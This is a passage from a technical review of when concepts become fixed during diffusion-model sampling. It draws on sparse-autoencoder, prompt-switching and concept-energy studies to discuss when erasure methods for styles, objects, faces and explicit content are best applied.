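A concept's name may still affect the image after the first 10 to 20 of 50 steps, because an output that has stopped changing still enters the network at every later step. Dropping the prompt tests this better than checking for convergence, but FID can stay low even if some images lose an object that the prompt asked for. Liu and colleagues report that their method slightly weakens the match between image and text and tends to produce simpler patterns and objects.

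The timing also varies between models. In PixArt-Alpha, which uses a different kind of network, freezing cross-attention after 10 steps raised FID from 9.7 to 11.3, while freezing it after 15 steps lowered it slightly to 9.5.

### Reading the layout during the first step

Attention maps show where the words of the prompt act, but not what else the network represents. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to get a broader view. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Because only a few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as grass or a face.

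The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 50 steps and recorded activations at the first, middle and last steps. Its network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent's grid in stages, processes it at its coarsest, and enlarges it again. They chose one cross-attention block from each of these three parts and recorded what it adds to the signal passing through it. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block at each of the three steps, using images generated from 200,000 captions. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, of which at most 10 or 20 could be active at any location.

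To find out what the features stand for, they generated images from another 40,000 captions and had existing vision models label and outline the objects. They labeled a feature "tree", for example, if the area where it was active matched the outline of a tree closely enough. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, and used a threshold of 0.5.

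With this dictionary, they could predict where an object would appear. At each location, they looked up the labels of the most active features and compared the labels' meaning with a noun from the prompt. The locations with a close match formed the predicted outline. They tested this on 5,000 new prompts.

At the first step, features from the middle block predicted the outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26. The network produces these activations while computing its first noise prediction, before the sampler has changed the latent. At that point, its prediction of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose until the middle of the run, then levelled off, partly because the vision models' outlines were imperfect.

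Tinaz and colleagues give only one accuracy as a number, 0.26. They rank the three blocks and report how much of the variation in the activations each autoencoder captures. The percentages below are for 20 active features and the pass that uses the prompt.

| Block | Grid | Layout accuracy | Variation captured: first step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking part | 16 × 16 | second | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
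| Middle | 8 × 8 | lowest (0.26 at first step) | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Enlarging part | 16 × 16 | highest | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

The middle block probably comes last because its grid is so coarse. The autoencoders miss between 35% and 55% of the variation, so a concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the network.

If the two outlines have the same area, an IoU of 0.26 means that about 41% of each lies inside the other. This average doesn't establish how much the first step reveals about the particular picture being generated. Marking the whole picture would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it, and skies and roads tend to be in the same places from one picture to the next.

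Even at the first step, Tinaz and colleagues could read a rough layout from the pass with the empty prompt, though less accurately. The latent at that step is pure noise, so with no prompt the features can reflect only the noise and the network's general tendencies in composition. The noise could well matter, because under DDIM sampling the initial latent and the prompt together determine the image. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the features at the first step would probably predict less about the final image.

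The more serious gap for erasure is that the test covers where an object will appear, not whether it will appear. The researchers supplied the noun and excluded nouns whose objects were missing from the finished image. An eraser that has to decide at step 0 whether an image will contain nudity would need to predict presence as well.

Early features are also less specific. Tinaz and colleagues scored how closely related each feature's labels are, and the average rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last. In one picture of a church, the outline covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last, which suggests that these had their own features by then.

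### Moving objects and changing styles

A feature can predict the layout without influencing it. To test for influence, the same researchers changed the middle block's activations during the first 20 sampling steps, the next 20 or the last 10.

In one intervention, the researchers tried to force an object into a chosen quarter of the image. For a prompt such as "An apple in a basket", they added the "apple" features at every location in that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They tested ten common objects in all four quarters and used a segmentation model to locate the centre of each object in the generated image. Random placement would put the centre in the chosen quarter 25% of the time.

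The other intervention was meant to change the image's style by adding a single feature across the whole image, for a cartoon look, a beach setting or a painted look. The researchers tested it on 1,000 prompts and counted a success whenever the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels rose by any amount. They also used LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference, to measure how much the image had changed.

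| Steps (of 50) | Object in chosen quarter | Strength used | Style similarity rose | Average rise | Change in image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 80% | 4000 | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| 20–40 | 35% | 400 | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| 40–50 | 23% | 1000 | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The strengths are for moving objects. The style rates follow the table in the paper, whose running text swaps the early and late values.)

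Interventions in the first 20 steps could move objects, but later ones hardly could. A rough layout is therefore readable from the activations at step 0 but not yet fixed. The stages are too wide to show exactly when it becomes fixed. The early intervention may have worked because of its first few steps alone, in which case the layout could have been fixed long before step 20.

The failures after step 20 also do not prove that the layout was fixed. Tinaz and colleagues used a tenth of the early strength in the middle stage and a quarter of it in the late stage, which was also half as long. A stronger intervention might have moved the objects, or it might have ruined the picture, since the middle-stage intervention already caused visible distortions. The U-Net also has connections that carry information around the middle block, and the pass with the empty prompt was not edited. The researchers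 suspect that both weakened their interventions. Editing several blocks at once might work later in the run.

The intervention is also a poor model of erasure. In Tinaz and colleagues' formula, the strength multiplies only what they add inside the chosen quarter. They subtract each feature direction only once outside it. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether an object can be added somewhere new, and hardly tests whether one can be removed.

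In a middle-stage run, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left of a picture. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the top left turned into a second book. This shows that an object's identity can still change after its position and rough shape are settled. An erasure method might therefore be able to replace an unwanted object fairly late in sampling. For the same reason, the model might bring the object back if erasure stops early.

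Style followed a different schedule. Early interventions rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, middle ones changed the style but kept the arrangement, and late ones altered only fine texture. The success rates understate the difference between stages, because even a tiny rise in similarity counts as a success and random changes would often produce one. The average rise was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

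The choice of features is a more plausible explanation for these failures than weak interventions. The intervention strengths were similar in all three stages, and for the cartoon feature the researchers tried a wide range without getting the style to appear early or late. Tinaz and colleagues picked features by looking at images that activated them at the middle step, then found counterparts at the other steps by comparing labels. Those labels name objects, so they are a poor guide to style. This is less of a concern for the cartoon feature, because the images that activated it most looked like cartoons at all three steps. Its effect still peaked in the middle, with an average rise of 0.019, against 0.010 early and 0.007 late.

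Even so, the network may represent style before anyone can control it this way. At all three times and in every block, some features were active across the whole image and seemed to represent its style or setting.

### Features that change during the run

Tinaz and colleagues compared three snapshots, each with its own dictionary. Two studies from 2026 instead use one dictionary for a whole run, which lets researchers follow a feature over time.

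*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) studied the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It found that the activations of the first 10 to 15 steps resemble one another, and that those of the remaining steps form a long second group, in which they differ from one another mainly in scale. This fits the early convergence of cross-attention and the levelling off in layout accuracy.

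Activations that change little from step to step can still contain new information. Yeung and colleagues recorded the activations every ten steps and predicted each set from the one before with a linear formula, which accounted for about two thirds of the variation. They trained their autoencoder on the remainder, so that its features would represent what was new at each point. Of these features, 21% had their largest effect after about step 30, including one that represents necklaces on display busts. When they trained an autoencoder on the unprocessed activations instead, only 3% of its features peaked so late. Whether the network seems to do anything new late in the run therefore depends partly on what researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct.

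Yeung and colleagues also changed the prompt partway through, for instance from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known points. From the five features that changed most, they could identify the right point in 60% of cases, against 25% by chance. The network's features therefore respond to a new prompt even after cross-attention has supposedly finished its work. This doesn't show that the picture changes to match, and the researchers say that the causal role of their features remains open.

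In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) built a single dictionary of features for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. They compared the five features that best represented a concept at the start with the best five at later steps. In a downsampling block, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run. Activity also shifted towards the middle and upsampling blocks, although the downsampling part still contributed the most for most concepts. An eraser that identifies a concept's features at a single step is therefore likely to miss some that represent it at other steps.

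Lei and Yao also used the dictionary for erasure. They took 139 prompts whose original images NudeNet had flagged for exposed body parts, and suppressed the relevant features throughout sampling. NudeNet then flagged only one image, for a bare foot. These features clearly influence the output, but because they suppressed them at every step, the result doesn't show which steps mattered.

The replacement for an erased object often kept the object's shape and position, which Lei and Yao attribute to coarse structure that forms early and persists. When they erased a green truck, a patch of green remained in its place. Styles were harder to erase because each was spread over many features. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened a style such as cyberpunk or Van Gogh's but did not remove it. Tinaz and colleagues could push an image towards a style with a single feature, but removing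 a style evidently takes many more.

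## Experiments that change the prompt partway through

An experimenter can estimate the commitment point by changing the prompt during sampling. The first k steps use one prompt, and the remaining steps use another prompt or none. The experimenter repeats this with different values of k, starting from the same initial latent each time, to find the flip point. If k is at or above the flip point, the finished image still matches the first prompt.

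Artists and tool builders changed prompts midway before anyone used the technique to measure when concepts form. *ATLAS* (2026) traces the technique to image editing by Hertz and colleagues in 2022. *PromptPaint* (2023) describes a painting tool that lets users change the prompt while the image forms. Early prompts tended to set the form and colour, and later ones the details, although sometimes even an early change made little difference. *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023) switched from a prompt for volcanoes to one for a spaniel. When the spaniel prompt covered only the last 40% of the steps, the image still matched the volcano prompt.

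### Dropping the prompt

The simplest of these experiments drops the prompt partway through and finishes the run with the unconditional prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues ran a "naked woman" test this way on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored the images with NudeNet. Five prompted steps out of 50 were enough to produce explicit nudity. After 30 prompted steps, when the signal weight is about 0.65, the images were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully prompted run.

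The test uses a single prompt that names little besides the concept. It shows that nudity can become fixed in the image within five steps, but not how often this happens when a longer prompt mentions nudity in passing.

### Why the network continues a concept without a prompt

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the unconditional prediction, which still depends on the latent. Once the latent contains enough of the concept, the unconditional prediction also shifts towards that concept.

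A short calculation shows how. Let q be the probability that a noisy latent came from an image with the concept c, judging from the latent alone. The best prediction without a prompt is an average over both possibilities:

ε(x_t, t, ∅) = q · ε(x_t, t, c) + (1 − q) · ε(x_t, t, not c)

Subtracting this from the prediction for c gives the bracket that guidance amplifies:

ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, ∅) = (1 − q) · [ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, not c)]

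As q approaches 1, the bracket approaches 0. The network then predicts nearly the same noise with or without the prompt, so dropping the prompt has little effect.

q also predicts how often the concept survives. As in the four-cluster example, if the model is perfect and the sampler adds fresh noise, sampling without a prompt will end at the concept with probability q. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) calls this probability the committor and estimates it by restarting sampling many times from a half-finished image.

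Guidance can raise q very quickly. On the coarse coordinate of the four-cluster example, the concept is at 8 and everything else is at −8. If 1% of all images show the concept, q averages about 7% after five of 50 DDIM steps on Stable Diffusion's schedule, with the prompt but without amplification (α = 1). With a guidance scale of 7.5 it averages about 94%, because guidance pushes the latent far past the point an unamplified run would reach. For a finer contrast, with the two groups at 1 and −1, q is still only about 1% even with guidance.

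On this account, Zhang and colleagues' result is expected for a concept that changes much of the picture, but the result also depends on the guidance scale. If guidance had been weaker in the first five steps, the unprompted network would probably have lost the concept more often.

### Replacing the prompt with another

If the prompt is dropped partway through sampling, the network can still continue the image it has started. Switching to a second prompt pulls the image towards something else, so the flip point depends on the second prompt.

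In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) used this test to find which steps matter for a given replacement, and chose timesteps for fine-tuning based on the results. When they switched the prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" after 5 steps, the apple stayed green, but switching from "fox" to "dog" halfway through a 30-step run still produced a dog.

The two pairs also differ in how much of the picture must change, so these results may not mean that a model generally settles colour before it settles what kind of animal to draw. Turning a green apple red changes the colour of a large area, whereas a fox and a dog can share a pose, an outline and much of their colouring. Both explanations from theory predict that the apple's colour will settle first, and neither requires colour in general to settle before identity.

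*Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models* (Agarwal, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading. It describes a system built at Adobe that saves computation by reusing latents from earlier users' prompts. One example compares two new prompts applied to the same half-finished image, a latent made for a brown horse in a green field. A prompt for a white horse worked at step 10 but failed at step 15, while a prompt for a bear still worked at step 20. A bear can keep the horse's bulk and brown colour, whereas turning the horse white means replacing the brown.

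Agarwal and colleagues also found that sampling generally fixed the layout within about 20% of the steps and the overall colours within about 40%, followed by the shape and size of objects and then the artistic style. After about half the steps, a new prompt no longer had any effect. These are rough observations, and the horse example doesn't fit them exactly, since its colour was fixed by 30% of the run.

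The flip point therefore depends on both prompts, not on a single concept. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which tried to mix two concepts in one image, similarly found that the best step for switching depended heavily on the prompts. It tested switches after 6 and 18 of 25 steps, among others. If the two prompts produced very different pictures, an early switch could erase the first concept almost entirely, and a late one could leave out the second.

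The basic pattern also appears outside diffusion. *ATLAS* ran the test on a model that generates an image scale by scale, starting with the coarsest. It used ten prompt pairs each for colour, object identity, style and texture. Switching prompts after the first scale produced an image closer to the second prompt for all four properties, while switching later left the image closer to the first prompt.

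### Reversing the guidance

Li and colleagues instead reversed the guidance partway through sampling, pushing the image away from the original prompt. Reversing it after about 5 of 50 steps wrecked the image's structure, reversing it after about 15 changed a person's attributes, and reversing it after about 25 altered only fine details. In the runs reversed after about 15 steps, a doctor became a model and a man became a woman. An old person and a young person both became middle-aged, so moving away from one extreme did not lead to the other. The researchers took these results as a reason to erase concepts by training against them only at the middle and late steps.

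The formula for the bracket suggests why the outcomes differ so much. Ordinary guidance fades as the concept appears in the latent, because the factor 1 − q falls towards zero. Reversed guidance removes the concept, so 1 − q rises to its maximum and the guidance stays at full strength until the run ends. In the coarse example, with real images at 8 and −8, a reversed scale of 7.5 gives an estimate of the clean image near −128 once the concept has gone. After an early reversal, 45 steps of this could easily ruin the structure.

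A late reversal has the opposite problem, because the push weakens as q approaches 1. At q = 0.95, a scale of 7.5 still gives a push equal to 37.5% of the difference between the two predictions, which may be enough to lower q and so strengthen the push. At q = 0.999, the push is under 1% of that difference, so the reversal has almost no effect. However, this calculation treats the prompt as a single concept that is either present or absent, and a real prompt also affects details that are still undecided late in the run.

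Li and colleagues show one set of pictures for each setting, so the results show the order of the stages but not their precise boundaries. Reversal also acts on everything in the prompt. If a prompt asks for a doctor in a hospital, reversal pushes the image away from both, so the damage after 5 steps doesn't show what removing only the doctor would do.

### Adding noise and denoising again

Li and Chen added noise to finished pictures and then denoised them, without changing the prompt. They concluded that every feature they tested in Stable Diffusion, from a car's background to a technician's apparent gender, forms in the first fifth of sampling.

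This method resembles that of Georgiev and colleagues, who in 2023 restarted the sampler from a latent saved partway through a run. Li and Chen point out that, unlike restarting, their method needs only the finished image and works with a deterministic sampler, which would reproduce the same image if restarted from a saved latent. They also expect their method to place a decision at a lower noise level, and so later in sampling, than restarting would, because the added noise may itself change the feature.

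With a perfect sampler that adds fresh noise, the two methods should agree on average. Khilar explains that such a sampler reverses the noising process, so it pairs noisy latents with finished images in the same proportions as noising does. Guidance and prediction errors break this match, so a gap between the two methods in Stable Diffusion would come from those as well as from the added noise. Li, Karan and Chen note that the methods are equivalent for language models, because cutting words from the end of a text involves no randomness.

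Adding noise and denoising is limited as a way to study erasure, because a concept that the prompt names should come back at any noise level if the experimenter denoises with the original prompt. The method suits features that the prompt leaves open, such as the technician's gender. To find when a requested concept is committed, the experimenter would also have to drop or change the prompt.

Khilar's restarts show how much the point at which a choice settles depends on the definition of "settled". The study used an unprompted image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Khilar paused 320 runs at 12 noise levels and restarted each paused image 12 times. A choice counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts from that level, and from each lower level, matched the original run's outcome.

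The choice between vehicle and animal settled at about twice the noise level at which the choice between particular animals did. The ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.5 as Khilar made the definition of "settled" more or less strict. Other reasonable definitions moved the estimates by about one level on the noise grid, a factor of 1.5. In the middle of Stable Diffusion's schedule, that factor amounts to about five of 50 steps. A difference of two or three steps between two papers may therefore reflect only their different definitions.

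Khilar also tried a method that needs less computation. It finds the noise level where a classifier's scores for many noisy images split into two groups. This method ranked pairs of classes in much the same order as the restarts did, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88. The times it gave were much less reliable, because rescaling the classifier's scores shifted them by a median factor of 4.5.

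### Success rates over many seeds

A few pictures can show that switching prompts at a given step can work, but not how often it does. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) tried the switch at each sampling step for about 800 descriptions of concepts in context, using five models and 100 random seeds. They started with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and later switched to one that added a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". They then asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about whether the concept was present.

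The success rate falls gradually as the switch comes later. For accessories worn by a person in Stable Diffusion 2.1, insertion succeeded 70% of the time when the switch came at about step 21 of 50, and 50% of the time at about step 27. These rates are averages over prompts and seeds, so for a single picture, insertion could stop working at step 15 or step 30.

Sammani and colleagues tested whether the curves depended on incidental choices. Four vision-language models gave similar curves for animals, and rewording the base prompt changed the curves only slightly. They also drew smaller samples from 1,000 seeds and found that 100 seeds were enough for a stable estimate.

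They also controlled for concepts that appear without being requested, such as mountains in a landscape. They discarded seeds whose base image already contained the concept and, when too few seeds remained, used guidance to steer the base image away from it. Otherwise, an image could count as a successful insertion even if the new prompt had contributed nothing. But this guidance may make the concept harder to insert later, which would make some common concepts seem to settle earlier than they do.

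Context clearly affected how early the prompt had to introduce a concept for it to appear in the image. In SDXL, the prompt had to add a horse to a living room earlier than a cat, and medical scrubs to a street scene earlier than to a hospital scene. This fits the account based on q. Once the latent clearly shows a living room, a horse is an unlikely way to complete it, so the new prompt needs more steps to add one.

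The strength of guidance probably matters too, but its effect is harder to predict, because stronger guidance commits the image to the first prompt sooner and also makes the second prompt better able to change it after the switch. Sammani and colleagues kept each model's default settings, so differences between their models may partly reflect differences in guidance.

They also used the curves to edit images, with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds per pair. They compared switching prompts late, when insertion succeeds 30% of the time, with switching early, when it succeeds 90% of the time. The CLIP similarity between the edited image and the original was 0.93 for late switches and 0.77 for early ones. Switching early made the new concept more likely to appear but also changed more of the rest of the picture.

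Sammani and colleagues also tested removal, which is what an eraser has to do. They started with the concept in the prompt and later switched to the base prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, removal tended to stop working considerably earlier in the run than insertion did, although the timing varied between concepts. They attribute this partly to the first steps, which steer the image towards the concept. Another possible explanation is that a prompt for an old person pulls the image towards old age, but a prompt for a person doesn't pull it away.

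The researchers found that measurements of removal were less stable, so they based their main results on insertion. Those results probably overstate how late an eraser can start if it only withholds the concept's name. An eraser that steers away from the concept, as reversed guidance does, may still succeed at steps where a neutral prompt would fail.

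## Timing compared across objects, identities, styles and explicit content

Prompt-switching experiments give a different flip point for almost every pair of prompts, which makes it harder to build an eraser with one schedule for all styles and another for all objects. Bandara and colleagues looked for a pattern across categories by comparing 36 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that the names of harmful concepts lose their influence on the network soonest and the names of styles last. Other experiments place style early in sampling, and very few measure the timing of a person's likeness.

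### How concept energy is computed

Bandara and colleagues measure a concept's influence inside the cross-attention layers. Each layer has several parallel heads, and each head has a fixed matrix that turns a token's vector into what a location in the latent receives.

The researchers break each head's matrix into simple components using singular value decomposition. Each component responds to one direction in the text encoder's output and writes one direction, v, into the network's features. They then calculate the concept energy as follows.

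1. They write a pair of prompts, one with the concept and one without it.
2. At each of 30 steps, they record what cross-attention adds to the features under each prompt. They average this over all locations in the image and take the difference between the two prompts, d(t).
3. They measure how far the difference extends along each component's output direction, ignoring its sign: δᵢ(t) = |⟨d(t), vᵢ⟩|.
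4. They average each δᵢ(t) over six pairs of prompts and combine the results for all components and heads: E(t) = √(Σ δᵢ(t)²).

The concept energy E(t) is roughly how much difference the concept's name makes at step t. Dividing E(t) by its sum over all 30 steps gives each step's share of the total, so faint and strong concepts can be compared.

### Thirty-six concepts

The comparison covers 12 concepts in each of three categories: objects, styles and what Bandara and colleagues call "content". The objects range from churches and mountains to umbrellas and pizza. The styles include painters such as Van Gogh and Klimt, and techniques such as watercolour and pixel art. "Content" here means harmful content, namely nudity, sexual content, blood, gore, violence, weapons, harassment, drug use, alcohol abuse, self-harm, hate symbols and fire. Elsewhere in the field, the word usually means whatever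 a picture shows, as opposed to its style. *Diff-Privacy* (2023), for example, gives the general order of image formation as layout, then content or structure, then texture and style.

The table gives the steps by which each category has released 50% and 90% of its energy, and the energy-weighted average step. All runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 30 steps.

| Concepts | SD 1.4: 50% | SD 1.4: 90% | SD 1.4: average step | SDXL: 50% | SDXL: 90% | SDXL: average step |
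|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 4.2 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Objects | 6.3 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| Styles | 8.7 | 22.4 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 12.9 |

A word with equal influence at every step would release half its energy by step 15 and 90% by step 27. All three categories release theirs much earlier. Even styles release half their energy in the first third of sampling, so their influence lasts longer than that of other concepts but does not start late.

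The categories overlap a good deal in timing. The standard error of the halfway point on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 0.8 steps for harmful content, 0.9 for objects and 1.1 for styles. With 12 concepts in each category, these errors imply a standard deviation of about three steps among harmful concepts or objects, and nearly four among styles. If the halfway points follow a normal distribution, a random object will reach its halfway point later than a random style about three times in ten. The gap between harmful content and styles is clear, but an engineer can't infer much about a concept's timing just from knowing that it is an object.

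Nudity, the concept erasure papers test most, may not be typical of harmful content in its timing. Alongside a test on nudity prompts, Bandara and colleagues report the share of concept energy in four stretches of the run: 43% in steps 0–5, 23% in steps 5–10, 22% in steps 10–20 and 12% in the last ten steps. If these shares describe nudity itself, it reaches 50% at about step 6.5 and 90% at about step 22. The first figure is close to the average for objects and the second to the average for styles. Both are much later than the average for harmful content.

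The share of a concept's energy released by a given step doesn't measure whether the concept will appear in the image. In Zhang and colleagues' test, five prompted steps out of 50 could be enough for explicit nudity. That corresponds to three steps out of 30, by which point nudity would have released only about 30% of its energy. The other 70% wasn't needed to make the concept appear in that run, though it may have made it clearer. An eraser that starts only after most of a concept's energy has been released could therefore be too late, and one that suppresses most of the energy could still let through enough for the concept to appear.

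### Does the energy fall for the same reason in every category?

Liu and colleagues found that cross-attention settles during the first part of sampling, so a concept's energy might fall simply because every word's influence does. To try to rule this out, Bandara and colleagues scored how well a word lines up with the components active at each step, then subtracted the average score of unrelated words such as "algorithm" and "philosophy". The scores for nudity, church and Picasso started high and fell towards zero, while those for unrelated words stayed near zero throughout.

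This check shows that the components are specific to the concept, but not that the decline is. In the formula, a word's score is its fixed overlap with each component multiplied by that component's activity at the given step, so all change over time comes from the activity. If every word in the prompt lost influence at the same rate, the scores for "Picasso" would still start high and fall to zero. The differences between categories are better evidence that the decline depends on the concept, because a decline common to all words would not produce them.

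Part of those differences, however, may come from the second step of the calculation, which averages over the image. In a 20-step run shown by Mola and colleagues, the attention map for the word "truck" becomes sparser over time. When a word acts on a smaller area, its average effect over the whole image falls, even if its effect on the object itself is as strong as before. A style acts on the whole image, so its average would not fall for this reason. Objects, and harmful concepts such as weapons, could then seem to fade sooner than styles because they cover less of the image. Measuring the energy only where the object appears would separate this effect from a real difference in timing.

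Styles are also less concentrated in a few attention heads. The five most active of the 128 heads account for 18.0% of the total contribution for styles, compared with 22.3% for objects and 23.0% for harmful content. This agrees with Lei and Yao's finding that a style is spread over many features. Heads in the middle block dominate for objects and harmful content, while styles also rely on heads in the enlarging part of the U-Net. That part works on finer grids, where texture is easier to represent, which may explain why styles have a longer influence.

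On SDXL the halfway points come about one step later than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the categories come in the same order. Bandara and colleagues conclude that the order depends on the type of concept rather than on the architecture. The comparison is only a modest test of this, because both models are U-Nets that take in the prompt through cross-attention.

### Style has an early deadline and a long influence

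Sammani and colleagues seem to find the opposite order. In their insertion tests, style was among the first features to become fixed, along with time of day, weather, season and colour. The success rate for inserting these concepts also dropped sharply, from 70% to 50% within a few steps. A person's age or gender could be added until around the middle of the run.

These categories kept much the same order in all five of their models, which included transformers as well as U-Nets, but the absolute timing varied. In rectified-flow models, which learn a nearly straight path from noise to image, a concept had to be added to the prompt earlier than in ordinary diffusion models. A step number from Stable Diffusion therefore can't be applied directly to a newer model such as FLUX, though the order of the concepts may still hold.

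The two results are compatible because they measure different things. An insertion test measures how late a style can be added to the prompt. Energy measures how long a style's name keeps affecting the image when it has been in the prompt from the start. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch, for example, requires removing colour from the whole picture early, but the pencil lines form much later. How late the style can be added therefore depends on the colour change, while how long it keeps affecting the image depends on both changes. Tinaz and colleagues' experiments fit between the two results, since a style feature worked best in the middle steps, when the arrangement was fixed but the surface could still change.

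Style also means different things in these studies. Sammani and colleagues used broad types such as sketch, painting and realistic, while half of Bandara and colleagues' styles are individual painters. Cubism distorts the shape of a face, but impressionist brushwork can leave it intact. Under frequency theory, Picasso's style should therefore form earlier than Monet's, and an average of the two times may not describe either painter.

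In Mola and colleagues' prompt-switching experiments, an apple's colour was fixed earlier in the run than the choice between a fox and a dog. This also seems to conflict with the energy measurements, but the apple's colour is a coarse feature, while the difference between a fox and a dog is a fine one. For the energy measurements, Bandara and colleagues compare a prompt that names an object with one that doesn't, and a picture with a church usually differs from one without a church in its broad shapes. The energy might well have lasted longer if they had compared "fox" with "dog".

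It would make sense to measure energy this way for erasers that redirect a concept to an anchor, with the anchor in the second prompt. A table of concepts and steps would then need a second column for the anchor.

### How erasers choose their steps

In their fine-tuning method, KSCU, Zhang and colleagues use a fixed starting step for each type of concept. Training starts at step 25 of 50 for styles and at step 15 for object classes and nudity. In both cases it continues to the end of the run.

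These rules agree with Bandara and colleagues' measurements surprisingly well, given that the two groups disagree about where to intervene. Linear interpolation between the 50% and 90% points gives a rough estimate of how much energy each category has released when KSCU starts training.

| Concepts | KSCU starts after | Energy already released (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 30% of the run | 70% |
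| Objects | 30% of the run | 59% |
| Styles | 50% of the run | 68% |

In each category, KSCU starts after roughly 60 to 70% of the energy has passed, so the two groups agree that styles come later than objects, and by about how much. They disagree about whether an eraser should act while the concept's name has the most influence or afterwards. Bandara and colleagues suppress a concept most strongly when its energy is highest, so most of their intervention comes before KSCU's training would begin.

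The agreement doesn't show that KSCU's starting points are the best ones, because Zhang and colleagues compared different starting steps only for nudity. For styles, they applied the same start at step 25 to a second set of prompts for Van Gogh and Picasso, and the edited models again produced neither style. A late start can therefore be enough to erase these two painters' styles, but without a comparison with earlier starts, this result is weak evidence about when the styles form.

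In *SDErasure* (2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues choose timesteps for each concept instead of each category. They report that each concept depends on a narrow subset of timesteps, which they find with a diffusion classifier. They also add a loss that preserves the model's early behaviour, which suggests that most of the erasing happens after the first steps.

A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to recognise what a picture shows. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), the researchers add known noise ε to a picture and ask the network to predict that noise once for each candidate label c. The prediction error is

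error(c) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

over several draws of noise and several timesteps. The label with the lowest error wins, because a correct description of the picture helps the network to tell picture from noise.

Running the classifier at a single timestep shows how useful a label is at that noise level. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs labelled by breed, accuracy was highest near t = 500, halfway through sampling. This is probably because too little of the animal remains at high noise for the breed to make a difference, while at low noise the animal is so clear that the label adds nothing. Telling breeds apart is a fine distinction, like telling a fox from a dog, so theory would predict a fairly late peak. Accuracy at telling whether an image contains a church should peak at higher noise.

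This is a sensible way to choose steps for training, because ESD and its successors can learn only at steps where the concept's name changes the network's prediction. But the classifier is run on noised copies of finished pictures, so it finds where a concept is easiest to recognize, and the concept may have been settled earlier in sampling. With the breeds, evenly spaced timesteps also gave better results than repeated tests near t = 500, so useful information about the breed was spread over a wide range of noise levels, even though one level was the best on its own. Miao and colleagues' narrow subsets may be the most efficient steps to train on, but the concept may also form at other steps.

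### When a face becomes recognisable

There is much less evidence on identities. None of the 36 concepts is a person or a named character. Sammani and colleagues tested ages and genders, but many people share these. Few studies directly measure when a particular face becomes recognisable, and the closest measurements come from research on protecting or restoring photographs of faces.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a method that uses a diffusion model to alter a portrait so that face-recognition software misidentifies the person. Intervening throughout the run produced severe distortions, so the researchers needed to choose which steps to alter. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to see what a face-recognition model responded to at each timestep. The highlighted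 areas were scattered at first, then gradually concentrated on areas such as the eyes, nose and cheeks as the timestep fell from about 50% to 10% of its maximum (steps 25 to 45 in a 50-step run). The method therefore intervenes only from a chosen timestep to the end.

This suggests that identity forms late, but the way it was measured may partly explain the result. *ReF-LDM* (2024) restores damaged photographs using other pictures of the same person. Its training loss includes a term that grows with the difference between the restored face and the real one, as measured by the face-recognition model ArcFace. The paper suggests that this term may be of little use at very noisy timesteps, because the network's guess at the finished picture looks nothing like the natural faces ArcFace was trained on. It therefore scales the term down at those timesteps according to the signal weight, which on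 Stable Diffusion's schedule would be 0.07 at the start of sampling and 0.53 halfway through. If this is right, a face-recognition model would identify faces poorly early in sampling even if the identity were already settled. A probe trained on the diffusion network's own activations might detect it sooner.

*Diff-Privacy* offers another kind of evidence because its method changes the conditions partway through sampling. To anonymise a photograph, it first learns a set of vectors that describe the picture and replace the prompt. It proposes using these vectors only in the initial stage, which keeps the general structure of the face, and then switching to the unconditional prediction in the middle and late stages to produce a different appearance. This works only if the initial stage does not fix the identity. However, the method also includes a separate guidance term for identity, so the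 new face can't be attributed to the timing of the switch alone.

The results for a cartoon character suggest the opposite. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) introduces an eraser that acts during sampling and tests it on Snoopy at different steps. Suppressing Snoopy in the first six steps removed him, whether or not the suppression continued afterwards. Starting after the sixth step did not reliably remove him. Restricting the method to the early steps also left another character, SpongeBob, almost unchanged.

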